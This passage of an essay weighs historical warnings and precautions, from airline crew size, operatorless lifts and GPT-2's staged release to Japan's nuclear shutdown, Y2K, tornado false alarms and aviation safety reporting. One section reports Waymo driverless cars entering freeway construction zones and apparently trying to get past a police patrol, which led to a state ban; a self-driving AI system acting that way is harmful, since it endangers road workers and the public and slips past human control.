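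The union also had some supporting evidence. In a voluntary reporting system, two-person crews reported straying from their assigned altitude significantly more often than three-person crews. When three-person crews reported a near collision that they had noticed in time to avoid, the third member had seen the other aircraft first in 37% of cases. That is about the share expected if all three were looking equally hard, and the other two might have seen it a moment later. The task force gave these reports little weight because nobody had verified them.

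A presidential task force decided that a third crew member would not make the DC-9-80 safer, and that the coming Boeing 757 and 767 could potentially fly safely with two. Two-person crews became standard, and flying became much safer. *Examples of automation that raised eyebrows before becoming mainstream*, a page by the driverless-car company Waymo, cites an 83% fall in the fatality rate of commercial aviation between 1998 and 2007, which it credits partly to technologies that assist pilots. Airlines were able to become extremely safe without a third crew member, though this doesn't prove that one would never have prevented a crash. Where the pilots' union succeeded in requiring a third crew member, airlines paid an extra salary on every flight for no detectable benefit.

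The union's safety concerns were more useful than its position on crew size. The task force thought the union had done the public a service by raising them, and recommended several measures in response, including collision-avoidance systems, fewer distractions in the cockpit and training for when a colleague falls ill. If the task force had dismissed the pilots as people guarding their jobs, it might have missed these cheaper remedies.

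ALPA is now fighting to keep the second pilot, because some manufacturers and airlines want to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. ALPA's *RCO Update* (2025) quotes the European regulator's conclusion that supporters could not sufficiently demonstrate that this would provide "an equivalent level of safety". The union's motives and its habit of objecting were much the same in both disputes. It appears to have been wrong about the third crew member, but the regulator has so far agreed with it about the second.

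### Lifts without operators

People who think the public fears new machines for no good reason often cite the automatic lift. Henn (2015) reported for NPR that engineers invented it around 1900 but that the public took more than 50 years to become comfortable with it. Lee Gray, quoted in Gizmodo, described people walking in, finding no operator and walking straight out. Manufacturers reassured passengers with a recorded voice that told them to press a button, an emergency telephone and a large red button marked "stop". In the usual telling, the turning point was a 1945 strike by New York's lift operators.

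The Timaru Herald's *Lift Workers' Strike* (1945) reported that on the strike's fifth day, thousands of people were unable to work and the strikers and building owners had agreed to arbitration. Mayor La Guardia estimated that the dispute had already cost employers and workers millions of dollars. According to Gizmodo, the strike kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs and cost the city $100 million in lost taxes.

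The figure of $100 million in lost taxes is hard to believe. If 1.5 million people each missed five days, it comes to more than $13 per person per day, when an American factory worker earned about $9 a day. It might be a reasonable estimate of lost business that somebody later reported as lost taxes.

The strike's effect is also unclear. It gave landlords a strong reason to want lifts without operators, without giving passengers new evidence that such lifts were safe. Technical limits, as well as fear, contributed to the 50-year delay. Early push-button lifts could answer only one call at a time, which suited a small block of flats but not an office tower, where several lifts had to share hundreds of calls. Gray's description of nervous passengers is plausible, but we can't tell from it how many there were or how much they delayed adoption.

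Some of the passengers' fear was probably misplaced. According to Gizmodo, older lifts had a gap between the floor and the car, and a person could fall before the operator could stop. Manufacturers added bumpers and automatic stopping before they removed the operator, so the lifts that people refused to ride were in some ways safer than the ones they were used to. But it was reasonable to want some control over a machine with nobody in charge, and the red button gave passengers that. In the terms used for the shop's database, the button changed the lift from one that acted alone to one that acted unless stopped.

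Caution about lifts without operators probably cost building owners many years of operators' wages. An anecdote about people stepping back out of these lifts cannot show how much of that cost was due to irrational fear and how much to machines that weren't ready for tall buildings.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. Many researchers ridiculed the decision, and some called it a publicity stunt. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human being could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop having babies. The joke contained a serious argument that a new tool is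 dangerous only if it adds to what people can already do.

OpenAI released two larger versions in May and August and the largest in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported "minimal evidence of misuse" in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, published with the last release. The company had monitored public forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, but the people involved showed little technical skill and there was no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the original announcement, so the warning itself may have drawn attention to the possibility of misuse.

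When no harm follows a warning, it can mean that the precaution worked or that there was little danger, and people still argue about which was true of the millennium bug. For GPT-2 there was probably little danger. Students at Brown University built and published a similar model during the delay in its release, partly to show that it was feasible, and no disaster followed. Researchers at Cornell University studied how well people could recognise the model's text and found diminishing returns to larger models, so withholding the largest one protected readers less than its size suggested. However, Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not easily observe skilled criminals or governments by monitoring forums, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

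The delay did little harm. For nine months, people building writing or programming tools had to use smaller versions of GPT-2, while four research organisations studied the model under special arrangements. OpenAI also learned that unskilled users were a less immediate threat than it had thought. A company that is unsure about a danger can reasonably accept a small setback to find out more, even if the danger turns out to be small.

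Anyone can now download models far more capable than GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues had predicted that an easy interface would let unskilled people misuse language models, and in November 2022 ChatGPT gave the public such an interface. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence campaigns that used its models, although it did not find that the models had greatly increased the campaigns' audience. OpenAI overestimated the danger of GPT-2 but correctly predicted how people would try to misuse later models. People who decided in 2019 that language models were nothing to worry about based that conclusion on a weak model.

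### Japan's nuclear shutdown

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Within 14 months, Japan had shut down all its reactors. This precaution cost much more than delaying GPT-2. Power companies replaced nuclear energy with imported coal, gas and oil, and the Japanese government estimated the extra cost at about 3.1 trillion yen a year, or 0.65% of national income. Electricity prices rose, and some people probably died because they heated their homes less.

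Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated how many in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2019, revised 2022). They used regional differences in dependence on nuclear power, which had supplied 44% of the electricity in Hokkaido and none in Okinawa. Prices therefore rose by different amounts, and they rose at different times because each power company needed the government's permission to raise them.

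The researchers collected monthly data for 21 large cities from 2007 to 2014. They first found that a 10% rise in price reduced household electricity use by about 3%, with a delay of about two months, by which time people had seen their bills. They then estimated how the price changed the effect of cold weather on deaths. In simplified form, with only the coldest hours shown, their equation is

log(*M*) = α*T* + δ log(*P*) + λ*T* log(*P*) + controls.

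*M* is the death rate in a city, *T* is the number of recent hours below freezing, and *P* is the price of electricity two months earlier. The controls include the season and each city's economy. If λ is positive, each freezing hour raises the death rate more when electricity is expensive.

Neidell and colleagues found that one extra hour below freezing raised the monthly death rate by about 0.028% compared with an hour of mild weather, and that a 10% rise in the price of electricity added another 0.01% for each such hour. They calculated that higher prices caused about 320 deaths a year in the 21 cities they studied, or 1,280 between 2011 and 2014. These cities contain 28% of Japan's population, so they scaled the figure up to more than 4,500 deaths nationally. For comparison, they cite a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation and a count of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation.

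The comparison with the accident depends on scaling the estimate up to all of Japan, because the 1,280 deaths estimated for the large cities are slightly fewer than the 1,362 from radiation and evacuation together. The researchers assumed that the rest of Japan had the same weather as the large cities and responded to prices in the same way. But the average city resident had about 2,000 freezing hours a year in Hokkaido and 43 in the Tokyo region. Many homes in the north also burn kerosene or gas, which should make them less sensitive to the price of electricity. The link between price and deaths persisted when the researchers left out the northern regions, which strengthens the evidence for the link more than for the national total.

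The calculation also appears to attribute the whole rise in electricity prices to the shutdown. But prices also rose by 14% in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, and by 15% in Chugoku, which had got only 3% of its electricity from nuclear power. Oil was expensive in those years. If Tokyo's price would have risen by 14% anyway, more than a third of its 38% increase was unrelated to the shutdown.

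The estimate also leaves out deaths that would raise it, such as those from the smoke of the coal and oil that replaced nuclear power. In a study that Neidell and colleagues discuss, He and Tanaka found that campaigns to save electricity after the accident also raised mortality, but in hot weather. Neidell and colleagues found that electricity prices had no significant effect on mortality then, and they suggest that people cut back on cooling more because of the campaigns than because of the price. Both studies imply that using less electricity was dangerous, though they disagree about when people died.

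These deaths should be compared with those the shutdown might have prevented in future accidents, since it couldn't undo the accident that had already happened. If the shutdown caused 4,500 deaths in four years, it would not have been justified even if it had been certain to prevent another accident as deadly as Fukushima. Preventing an accident that would kill 45,000 people would justify it only if the shutdown made such an accident at least ten percentage points less likely over those four years. Japan had run dozens of reactors for decades with one accident on Fukushima's scale, so a risk that high is hard to believe. Even if the true death toll was half the estimate, the shutdown probably caused more deaths than it prevented.

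This is a stronger argument against keeping every reactor off for years than against stopping them for inspection. The tsunami had just shown that the plant's owners and regulators had misjudged a serious hazard, and other plants stood on the coast. The deaths came from the price of electricity, so the government could also have inspected the safest reactors first or subsidised heating in winter. Telling the public that it had a "nuclear phobia" would not have helped people who couldn't afford to heat their homes.

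Some supporters of nuclear power made the finding sound simpler than it was. Neidell and colleagues published a first version of their paper, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), whose abstract suggested that the decision to stop nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the Fukushima accident. World Nuclear News covered it in October 2019 under the headline *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds*. The revised paper still makes the comparison, but its abstract no longer does.

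### Driverless cars

A long ban on driverless cars would probably have caused many injuries, though a cautious person could reasonably have wanted all the cars off public roads after one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Waymo calculates that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 and had 82% fewer crashes with injuries, or 841 fewer, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It also calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

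Waymo has an obvious interest in these figures, and it had to make some judgements to produce them. For example, it assumes that police never hear about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes. Without this assumption, the reduction is still about 74%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, independently reached a similar result. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes. It also found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police, although the reduction was only 35% in San Francisco.

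The evidence about deaths is weaker because Americans suffer only a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so about three would be expected in the distance Waymo has driven. The comparison is also with all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, and a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. But the average driver is the right standard for deciding whether replacing ordinary traffic would reduce injuries, since that traffic includes drunk and exhausted drivers.

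By Waymo's figures, its cars prevent about three injury crashes for every million miles they drive in place of people. A city that kept them out for a year, and so lost ten million driverless miles, would have about 31 more injury crashes if people drove those miles instead. The increase would be smaller if some passengers took a train or stayed at home. Marc Andreessen's claim that delay leads to deaths is therefore at least partly right here if it is extended to injuries, and the evidence is much better than for AI in general.

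Waymo's success does not clearly support moving fast, however. According to IIHS, the project began in 2009 and first offered driverless service to the public 11 years later, in 2020. The company then expanded city by city.

On 18 May 2026, however, Waymo's cars drove into active construction zones on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduced a post by a passenger who said the car went through cones, swerved around trucks and drove away from the police. Waymo stopped its freeway rides, updated the software and prepared to resume them at the end of July.

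In November three Waymo cars entered another construction closure, on Route 101, and a fourth appeared to try to get past a police patrol that was holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* quotes a spokesman who called the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets.

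The 82% figure is little help in judging this order because Waymo's benchmark for human drivers excludes freeways. A car can reliably avoid collisions at city junctions and still mishandle a line of cones with people working behind it. The first software update evidently didn't solve the problem, so the state reasonably asked for proof before the cars returned. The order applied only to freeways, so it kept most of the benefit of the cars while removing their authority to drive where they had failed. Calling the regulators Luddites or citing the cones as a reason to ban all driverless cars would ignore half of the evidence.

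### Foolish warnings that nobody gave

A famous warning about the dangers of railways may never have been given. According to a story repeated since the nineteenth century, Bavaria's medical authorities advised against Germany's first steam railway, which opened between Nuremberg and Fürth in 1835. They supposedly thought that the rapid motion would give passengers a brain disease, and that just seeing a passing train could do the same to bystanders, so the line would need a high fence on both sides.

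The sociologist Bernward Joerges investigated the story in *Expertise Lost* (1994). He found many people who cited the doctors' report, but not the report itself. Archives lose documents, so this doesn't prove that no doctor wrote anything of the kind. But a claim about what an official body decided needs better support than writers who copied one another. The railway opened anyway, so even a real report would not be evidence that medical caution held anything back.

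American speakers have a similar favourite, a letter in which Martin Van Buren, then governor of New York, begs President Jackson to protect the canals from railways, complaining that trains travel as fast as 15 miles an hour. The letter is dated January 1829, but Jackson did not become president until March.

Other stories are partly true. In 1865 Britain did require someone to walk in front of every road locomotive with a red flag. The law was meant for heavy steam engines, which shared the roads with horses. Parliament passed it 20 years before Karl Benz built his first car, though people now tell the story as a joke about officials who were terrified of the motor car. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878, but a speed limit of four miles an hour stayed in force until 1896. The limit did more damage than the flag and may well have held back British carmakers.

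The story of GPT-2 has changed in a similar way. OpenAI described some fairly ordinary kinds of misuse and released the model in stages, but people often recall that it called the model "too dangerous to release", as if it had predicted a catastrophe. The exaggerated version makes the company look more foolish and its later warnings easier to dismiss.

These stories help people present technological change as a series of victories over timid critics. A speaker describes an absurd old fear, reminds the audience that everyone now uses the technology, and lets them conclude that today's critics will look just as silly. The speaker doesn't have to discuss what today's critics are worried about. Waymo uses the lift this way, remarking that it is "now hard to believe" that passengers were once reluctant to ride without an operator. The comparison is partly fair, since people do get used to safe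 machines. But a list of inventions that became mainstream leaves out the ones people were right to abandon, such as the X-ray machines that shoe shops once used to fit children's shoes.

An absurd warning also draws attention away from the sensible ones that people could have given at the time. One real danger of early railways was that some companies locked passengers into their carriages. In May 1842 a train from Versailles to Paris derailed and caught fire, and more than 50 people died, many of them because they could not open the doors. French railways then stopped locking passengers in. A person who had objected to the locks a month earlier would have been right, and leaving the doors unlocked would have cost almost nothing.

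## What the historical cases can and cannot show

Comparing Challenger and Titan with GPT-2 and the third pilot cannot show how often warnings are right, because neither set of cases is a representative sample, even if every detail is accurate. Disaster investigators start with an accident and look for anyone who foresaw it. In a large organisation they will usually find someone, and they have little reason to interview people who objected to flights that landed safely. People who collect foolish warnings start with technologies that turned out well, such as railways and lifts, so they rarely come across a warning that was right.

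A dispute about regulation shows how much conclusions can depend on the choice of cases. The political scientist David Vogel compared prominent American and European decisions about health and environmental risks, and concluded that Europe had overtaken the United States in caution after 1990. *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow et al., 2013) reports a comparison of 100 representative risks between 1970 and 2004. Europe and the United States were equally cautious throughout on about a third of them, and only 5% showed the full reversal that Vogel described. Wiener and colleagues were defending their own book against his, but their sample is a better guide to regulation as a whole than a few prominent cases.

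Knowing how a case ended also changes how people judge it. Fischhoff (1975) gave students an account of a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. He told each of four groups a different ending, told a fifth group nothing, and asked everyone how likely they would have thought each ending (*Hindsight bias*). People who believed an outcome had happened tended to see it as having been relatively inevitable, which Fischhoff called "creeping determinism". In *Judgment and Decision Making*, he traces the idea partly to a study of Pearl Harbor. After the attack, people blamed the navy's commander for missing signals that had been buried in noise. Boisjoly's memo about the O-rings now looks prophetic, but every damaged joint had held when he sent it to his managers at Thiokol.

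FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replication studies, lists one successful replication of the original experiment, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. Hindsight may therefore distort judgement less than the experiment's fame suggests. People's choice of cases would still be biased even if hindsight had no effect.

### An attempt to count false alarms

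The main attempt to count false alarms is Hansen and Tickner's chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). For the first volume, in 2001, the editors had invited industry to submit examples of needless precautions, but no suitable ones emerged. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and found 88 cases that somebody had called over-regulation. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist.

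| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm on which regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution that creates another risk | 6 | Removing nitrites from cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were a mass vaccination against swine flu, the slow approval of food irradiation, and the planting of extra corn to guard against a blight that did little damage when it returned. Hansen and Tickner concluded that "fear of false positives is misplaced".

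That conclusion is too strong, partly because of where the list came from. Most of the cases came from four works, written largely by people arguing that regulators overreact. The count is good evidence that such critics often called a precaution needless without being able to show it. But it can't show what share of all precautions are needless, because the list leaves out sensible precautions that nobody attacked and pointless ones that nobody studied.

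The definition also places the burden of proof on anyone who calls a precaution needless. Hansen and Tickner considered 32 cases settled, of which four, or 12.5%, were false alarms. If the 32 unsettled cases all turned out to be harmless, the share would rise to 36 in 64, or 56%. Leaving out alarms on which regulators never acted makes sense in a study of regulation, but not in a study of warnings. Such alarms can still affect what people do, as when British parents left children unvaccinated because of the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism.

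Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objected that an earlier version of the count labelled some risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as measurements. The final list still includes monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that food regulators generally consider safe, among the real risks. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

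Acting on a warning may have been reasonable even when it really was a false alarm. In January 1976 a new strain of flu, similar to the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, killing one of them. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. No epidemic followed, and officials suspended the programme over a link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, after about 40 million people had received the vaccine.

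The syndrome struck at most about one vaccinated person in 100,000, and six of the first 107 reported patients died. Vaccinating all 200 million Americans would therefore have killed roughly 110 people, while the 1968 flu pandemic had killed about 33,000. If the vaccine prevented half the deaths in a similar epidemic, vaccination would save lives on average if the chance of that epidemic was above about one in 150. The experts had reason to think it was higher, since every new strain they knew of had led to a major epidemic. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the disease reappeared, but the committee hardly discussed this option. It might have avoided nearly all the harm, though officials feared that they could not distribute the vaccine in time.

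### The millennium bug

People still disagree about whether the precautions against the millennium bug were needed. Programmers had recorded years with two digits to save storage space, so a computer could treat 2000 as 1900 and get date calculations wrong. American businesses and government spent about $100 billion on checks and repairs, and there was very little disruption on 1 January 2000.

The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the threat was real and the spending necessary. Tests support the claim that the threat was real. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Thomas (2017) describes a test in which the carmaker Chrysler set the clocks at an assembly plant forward to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down, so no one could get in or out, and the machines that recorded working hours failed. Thomas led the consulting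 firm Deloitte's work on the bug, so he had a professional stake in it, but Chrysler's test could easily have found no faults.

The economist John Quiggin, one of the few sceptics at the time, points out in *Y2K* that schools, small businesses and whole countries that did little to prepare had few serious problems. He thinks most organisations should have repaired faults as they appeared, and complains that hardly anyone seriously evaluated the programme.

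Comparing those who prepared for Y2K with those who didn't is the right approach, but the unprepared also got some help, because software companies distributed their repairs worldwide (The Conversation, *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*). Poorer countries also depended less on computers (The CFO, *Y2K aftermath*, 2000). Some of the trouble abroad may have gone unreported. The Senate committee's chairman said that many people were too embarrassed to talk about their problems (Deseret News, *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*).

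The most useful evidence comes from people who examined their systems before 2000 and published what they found. In July 1998 the computer scientist Ross Anderson told Cambridge University that there was perhaps a 5% chance of serious national disruption and a 20% chance of no measurable economic damage. The university's departments and colleges then checked their equipment. Three weeks before the new year, Anderson reported in *The Millennium Bug* (1999) that none of the faults they found would have seriously affected the university, even if everyone had ignored them until January. He withdrew much of his warning, and remarked that journalists had covered it heavily but found the reassurance boring.

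Other tests also found faults that were real but rare. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers, of which 83 used dates and about three would have malfunctioned. Forecasters had expected 2–3% of chips built into equipment to fail, but by late 1999 tests suggested 0.001%. A single verdict on the millennium bug would therefore be misleading, because the warning was right about large organisations with old software full of dates, such as banks, but badly exaggerated for small businesses and microwave ovens.

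### What mockery says about truth

Anderson had first met the problem in 1986 at a bank, where his manager warned that new accounting software would start to fail in 1999. The response was "vitriolic", Anderson recalls, and the bank would tolerate no opposition to its plan. The manager resigned, and the bank eventually spent a fortune on the fault. After a story like this, it is tempting to think that scorn is a sign that a warning is true. Whether it is depends on the ratio

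*m* = Pr(people mock the warning | it is true) / Pr(people mock the warning | it is false).

As with the engineer's objections, the ratio multiplies the odds, so mockery is not evidence for or against a warning if people mock true and false warnings equally often. Suppose 100 of 1,000 warnings are true, so a warning has a 10% chance of being true before anyone reacts to it.

| How people mock | True warnings mocked | False warnings mocked | *m* | Chance that a mocked warning is true |
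|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 30 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 1 | 10% |
| Mostly at bad warnings | 15 of 100 | 405 of 900 | 1/3 | 3.6% |
| Mostly at true warnings that threaten their plans | 60 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 2 | 18% |

Even in the last row, more than four in five mocked warnings are false. But a manager can't dismiss them for that reason, because every figure in the final column is higher than the 2% risk the online shop could accept.

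History books can give a different impression. Suppose that people mock true and false warnings equally often, and that writers later record half of the mocked warnings that came true, because disasters followed, but only 1% of those that didn't. They would record 15 of the 30 true warnings and about three of the 270 false ones. A reader would conclude that roughly 85% of the mocked warnings came true, when only 10% did. Someone who collected old panics would make the opposite error. Nobody seems to have measured *m* for warnings about technology, which would require a list of warnings compiled before the outcomes were known.

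### Features of a good warning

A warning's content may be more informative than people's reactions to it. It seems worth checking whether the person giving the warning explains how the harm would happen, has direct access to the system, proposes a test that could prove the warning wrong, and says what would lead them to withdraw the objection. Anderson's manager met at least the first three criteria. He knew the bank's software and could explain the fault, and he predicted that 180-day deposits would fail first, 180 days before the millennium.

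| Warning | Outcome | Mechanism | Access | Test | Condition for lifting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thiokol's engineers on cold O-rings | Right | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Rajan on finance | Largely right | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Miller on Uber's test cars | Right | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lochridge on Titan's hull | Partly right | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The pilots' union on the third crew member | Apparently wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
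| OpenAI on GPT-2 | Mostly wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The features are a poor guide to whether a warning is true. OpenAI's warning had all four and was mostly wrong about GPT-2, while Rajan's offered no test and was largely right. The features are more useful for making mistakes easier to discover, because they give people something to check, which a vague sense that a technology is dangerous does not. OpenAI looked for misuse, found little and released the whole model within nine months. The presidential task force could check the pilots' claims against accident records.

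Drawing up such a list after the outcomes are known is unreliable, because anyone can find features that fit six familiar cases. A fair test would have people score new warnings before the outcomes are known, then check whether high-scoring warnings come true more often. Requiring that a warning be tested also puts some serious warnings at a disadvantage. Rajan could not cause a financial crisis to test his warning, and people who warn of an unprecedented disaster have the same difficulty. Such warnings have to be judged mainly on the mechanism they propose.

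The shop's engineer could do better by running the agent on a copy of the database containing 1,000 pairs of customers who share a name, and agreeing beforehand to drop her objection if it merges none of them. If the pairs are typical, that result would give 95% confidence that the agent wrongly merges fewer than about 0.3% of such pairs.

### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

Some managers discourage doubtful warnings because they fear that people who hear too many will ignore the true ones. Most research on this "cry-wolf effect" concerns the weather. Tornado warnings are useful for studying it because for years about three in four of those issued in the United States were false alarms.

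Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across parts of the United States with different false alarm rates. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common. A one-standard-deviation increase in the rate was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether residents of the south-eastern states took protective action. Residents' impressions of the rate were unrelated to the actual rate. Surprisingly, those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

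Simmons and Sutter measured casualties, which matter more than what people say they do in a storm. But places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, and a regression can adjust only for differences the researchers measured. False alarms probably do reduce trust in some circumstances, but not always. Weather warnings are also an imperfect guide to the workplace. Sheltering from a tornado that never arrives takes a few minutes, while an engineer's objection may delay a project by months, so her colleagues might lose patience sooner.

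The wording of a warning also affects how much people trust it. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes research by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, who found that people trusted warnings more and were more likely to follow them when the warnings included a probability. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) similarly advises agencies that openness can reduce scepticism. An engineer who warns of a 5% chance of merged accounts has not raised a false alarm if no accounts are merged. After 100 such forecasts, her colleagues can check whether about five came true.

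## Safety practices that let caution be heard without giving it a veto

Several industries have developed ways to take objections seriously without letting every objection block a decision. Most of these practices require someone to examine the objection but leave the final decision to someone other than the objector. An organisation that silences doubtful warnings will miss some true ones, while one that stops whenever somebody objects will keep paying for precautions it no longer needs, such as a third pilot in an airliner's cockpit.

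### The idea of a safety culture

A group of experts introduced the term "safety culture" in a report to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986. The group's later IAEA report, *Safety Culture* (1991), defined it as the characteristics and attitudes that ensure that safety issues, "as an overriding priority", "receive the attention warranted by their significance". An overriding priority sounds like a veto, but giving issues attention in proportion to their significance means giving small dangers little. The group came closer to the second idea when it advised regulators to accept some remaining risk and not to stifle innovation by insisting on old methods.

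The group wanted workers to have a questioning attitude. It advised managers not to reward output alone, and not to punish errors in a way that encourages people to hide them. One of its questions for judging a power plant is whether managers and peers respect a good safety attitude, and a plant where people mock caution would fail on that question.

The first expert account of the Chernobyl accident mostly blamed the operators. The experts revised it in 1992, after learning more about the reactor. Inserting the control rods to shut it down could briefly increase its power. Engineers had noticed this at another Soviet plant in 1983, but nobody had properly warned the operators at Chernobyl. The operators had broken rules, but even very careful operators would not have known about this danger. So a poor safety culture can't be only a fault of the people nearest the accident.

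The British psychologist James Reason developed this point in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), arguing that an organisation can be safe only if it knows its own dangers, which depends on people reporting their mistakes. They will do so only in what he called a just culture, where managers punish recklessness but not honest error. One test of honest error is whether a colleague with similar training would probably have done the same in that situation. By then the idea had spread well beyond nuclear power, and the IAEA (2002) described it as vital to discussions of safety in many industries.

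Critics object that nobody can measure a safety culture reliably. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, from the British rail industry's safety body, finds no universal definition and lists several, from "a safety ethic" to "the way we do things around here". Surveys can record attitudes, but employees who fear their managers may also be afraid to answer honestly. The IAEA's experts expected every organisation that read their advice to reply, "But this is what we do already". Investigators who know that an accident happened can easily find a bad culture behind it.

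Safety work can also become paperwork that protects nobody. In *Safety clutter* (2018), Rae, Provan and colleagues describe how procedures accumulate because people add them readily and seldom remove them. A manager who proposes scrapping a useless form may look careless, so she too faces a penalty, in her case for sensibly reducing caution. Measuring the wrong danger is just as unhelpful. On the day in 2010 when the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded and killed 11 workers, visiting executives were celebrating the rig's seven years without an injury that cost working time. That record covered accidents such as falls and crushed fingers, and gave very little indication of the risk of a blowout.

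These criticisms are good reasons to judge an organisation by its specific practices rather than its general culture. Each practice can then be judged by which step it repairs in the process that leads from talk scorning caution to giving an AI system authority.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. NASA (2021) recounts that the United pilots told their company, but airlines had no way to share such information.

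In April 1976 NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to collect confidential reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter with questions before staff remove everything that could identify the reporter and destroy the original. The FAA funds the system, but NASA runs it, so pilots don't have to report their own mistakes to the agency that regulates them. AOPA, an American pilots' association, recalls that people were sceptical at first.

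The FAA also gives some immunity to pilots who report their own violations. It will not fine a pilot or suspend her licence for a violation she reports within ten days, as long as the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and came after five years without another. These conditions are sensible because immunity for everything would protect reckless pilots. The FAA treats a report as a sign of "a constructive attitude", which is almost the opposite of treating caution as a defect.

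Confidential reporting lowers the penalty people expect for speaking up. It also helps the honest adviser in Stephen Morris's model, who stays quiet to protect her credibility. An objection can't damage it if her manager doesn't know who made it. Anonymity usually prevents anyone from questioning the reporter or judging how well she knows the system, but NASA's analysts can do both before they remove her name.

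The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month in its early days and more than 8,800 a month in 2023, for a total of 2,068,784 by the end of that year. In an article by the business aviation association NBAA (2012), the system's director said that it had never breached a reporter's confidentiality in its first million reports. She also credited those reports with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight.

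This is strong evidence that people will report their own mistakes if they trust the system, but weaker evidence that the reports made flying safer, because airlines adopted better aircraft, training and collision warnings over the same decades. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* also warns against drawing statistical conclusions from the number of reports. A rise could mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots are more willing to admit mistakes.

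The main expense of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is analysts' time. By the end of 2023, NASA had issued 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports, although researchers also use many of the others. A manager who received 280 warnings for each one worth passing on might well start to penalise people for weak ones, whereas ASRS pays specialists to sort the reports.

NASA has no direct authority to correct the problems reported to it. After it notified Los Angeles airport about confusing taxiway markings, the airport said the markings met the standards but that it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway. The airport took the reports into account but made its own decision. Companies could use a similar system for AI agents to learn about a dangerous access token at another company before an agent found the same kind of token in their own files.

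### Legal protection for AI staff

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, even though he stood to lose nearly $2 million in equity. The company backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter about the lack of protection for people like them. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried them involved legal conduct.

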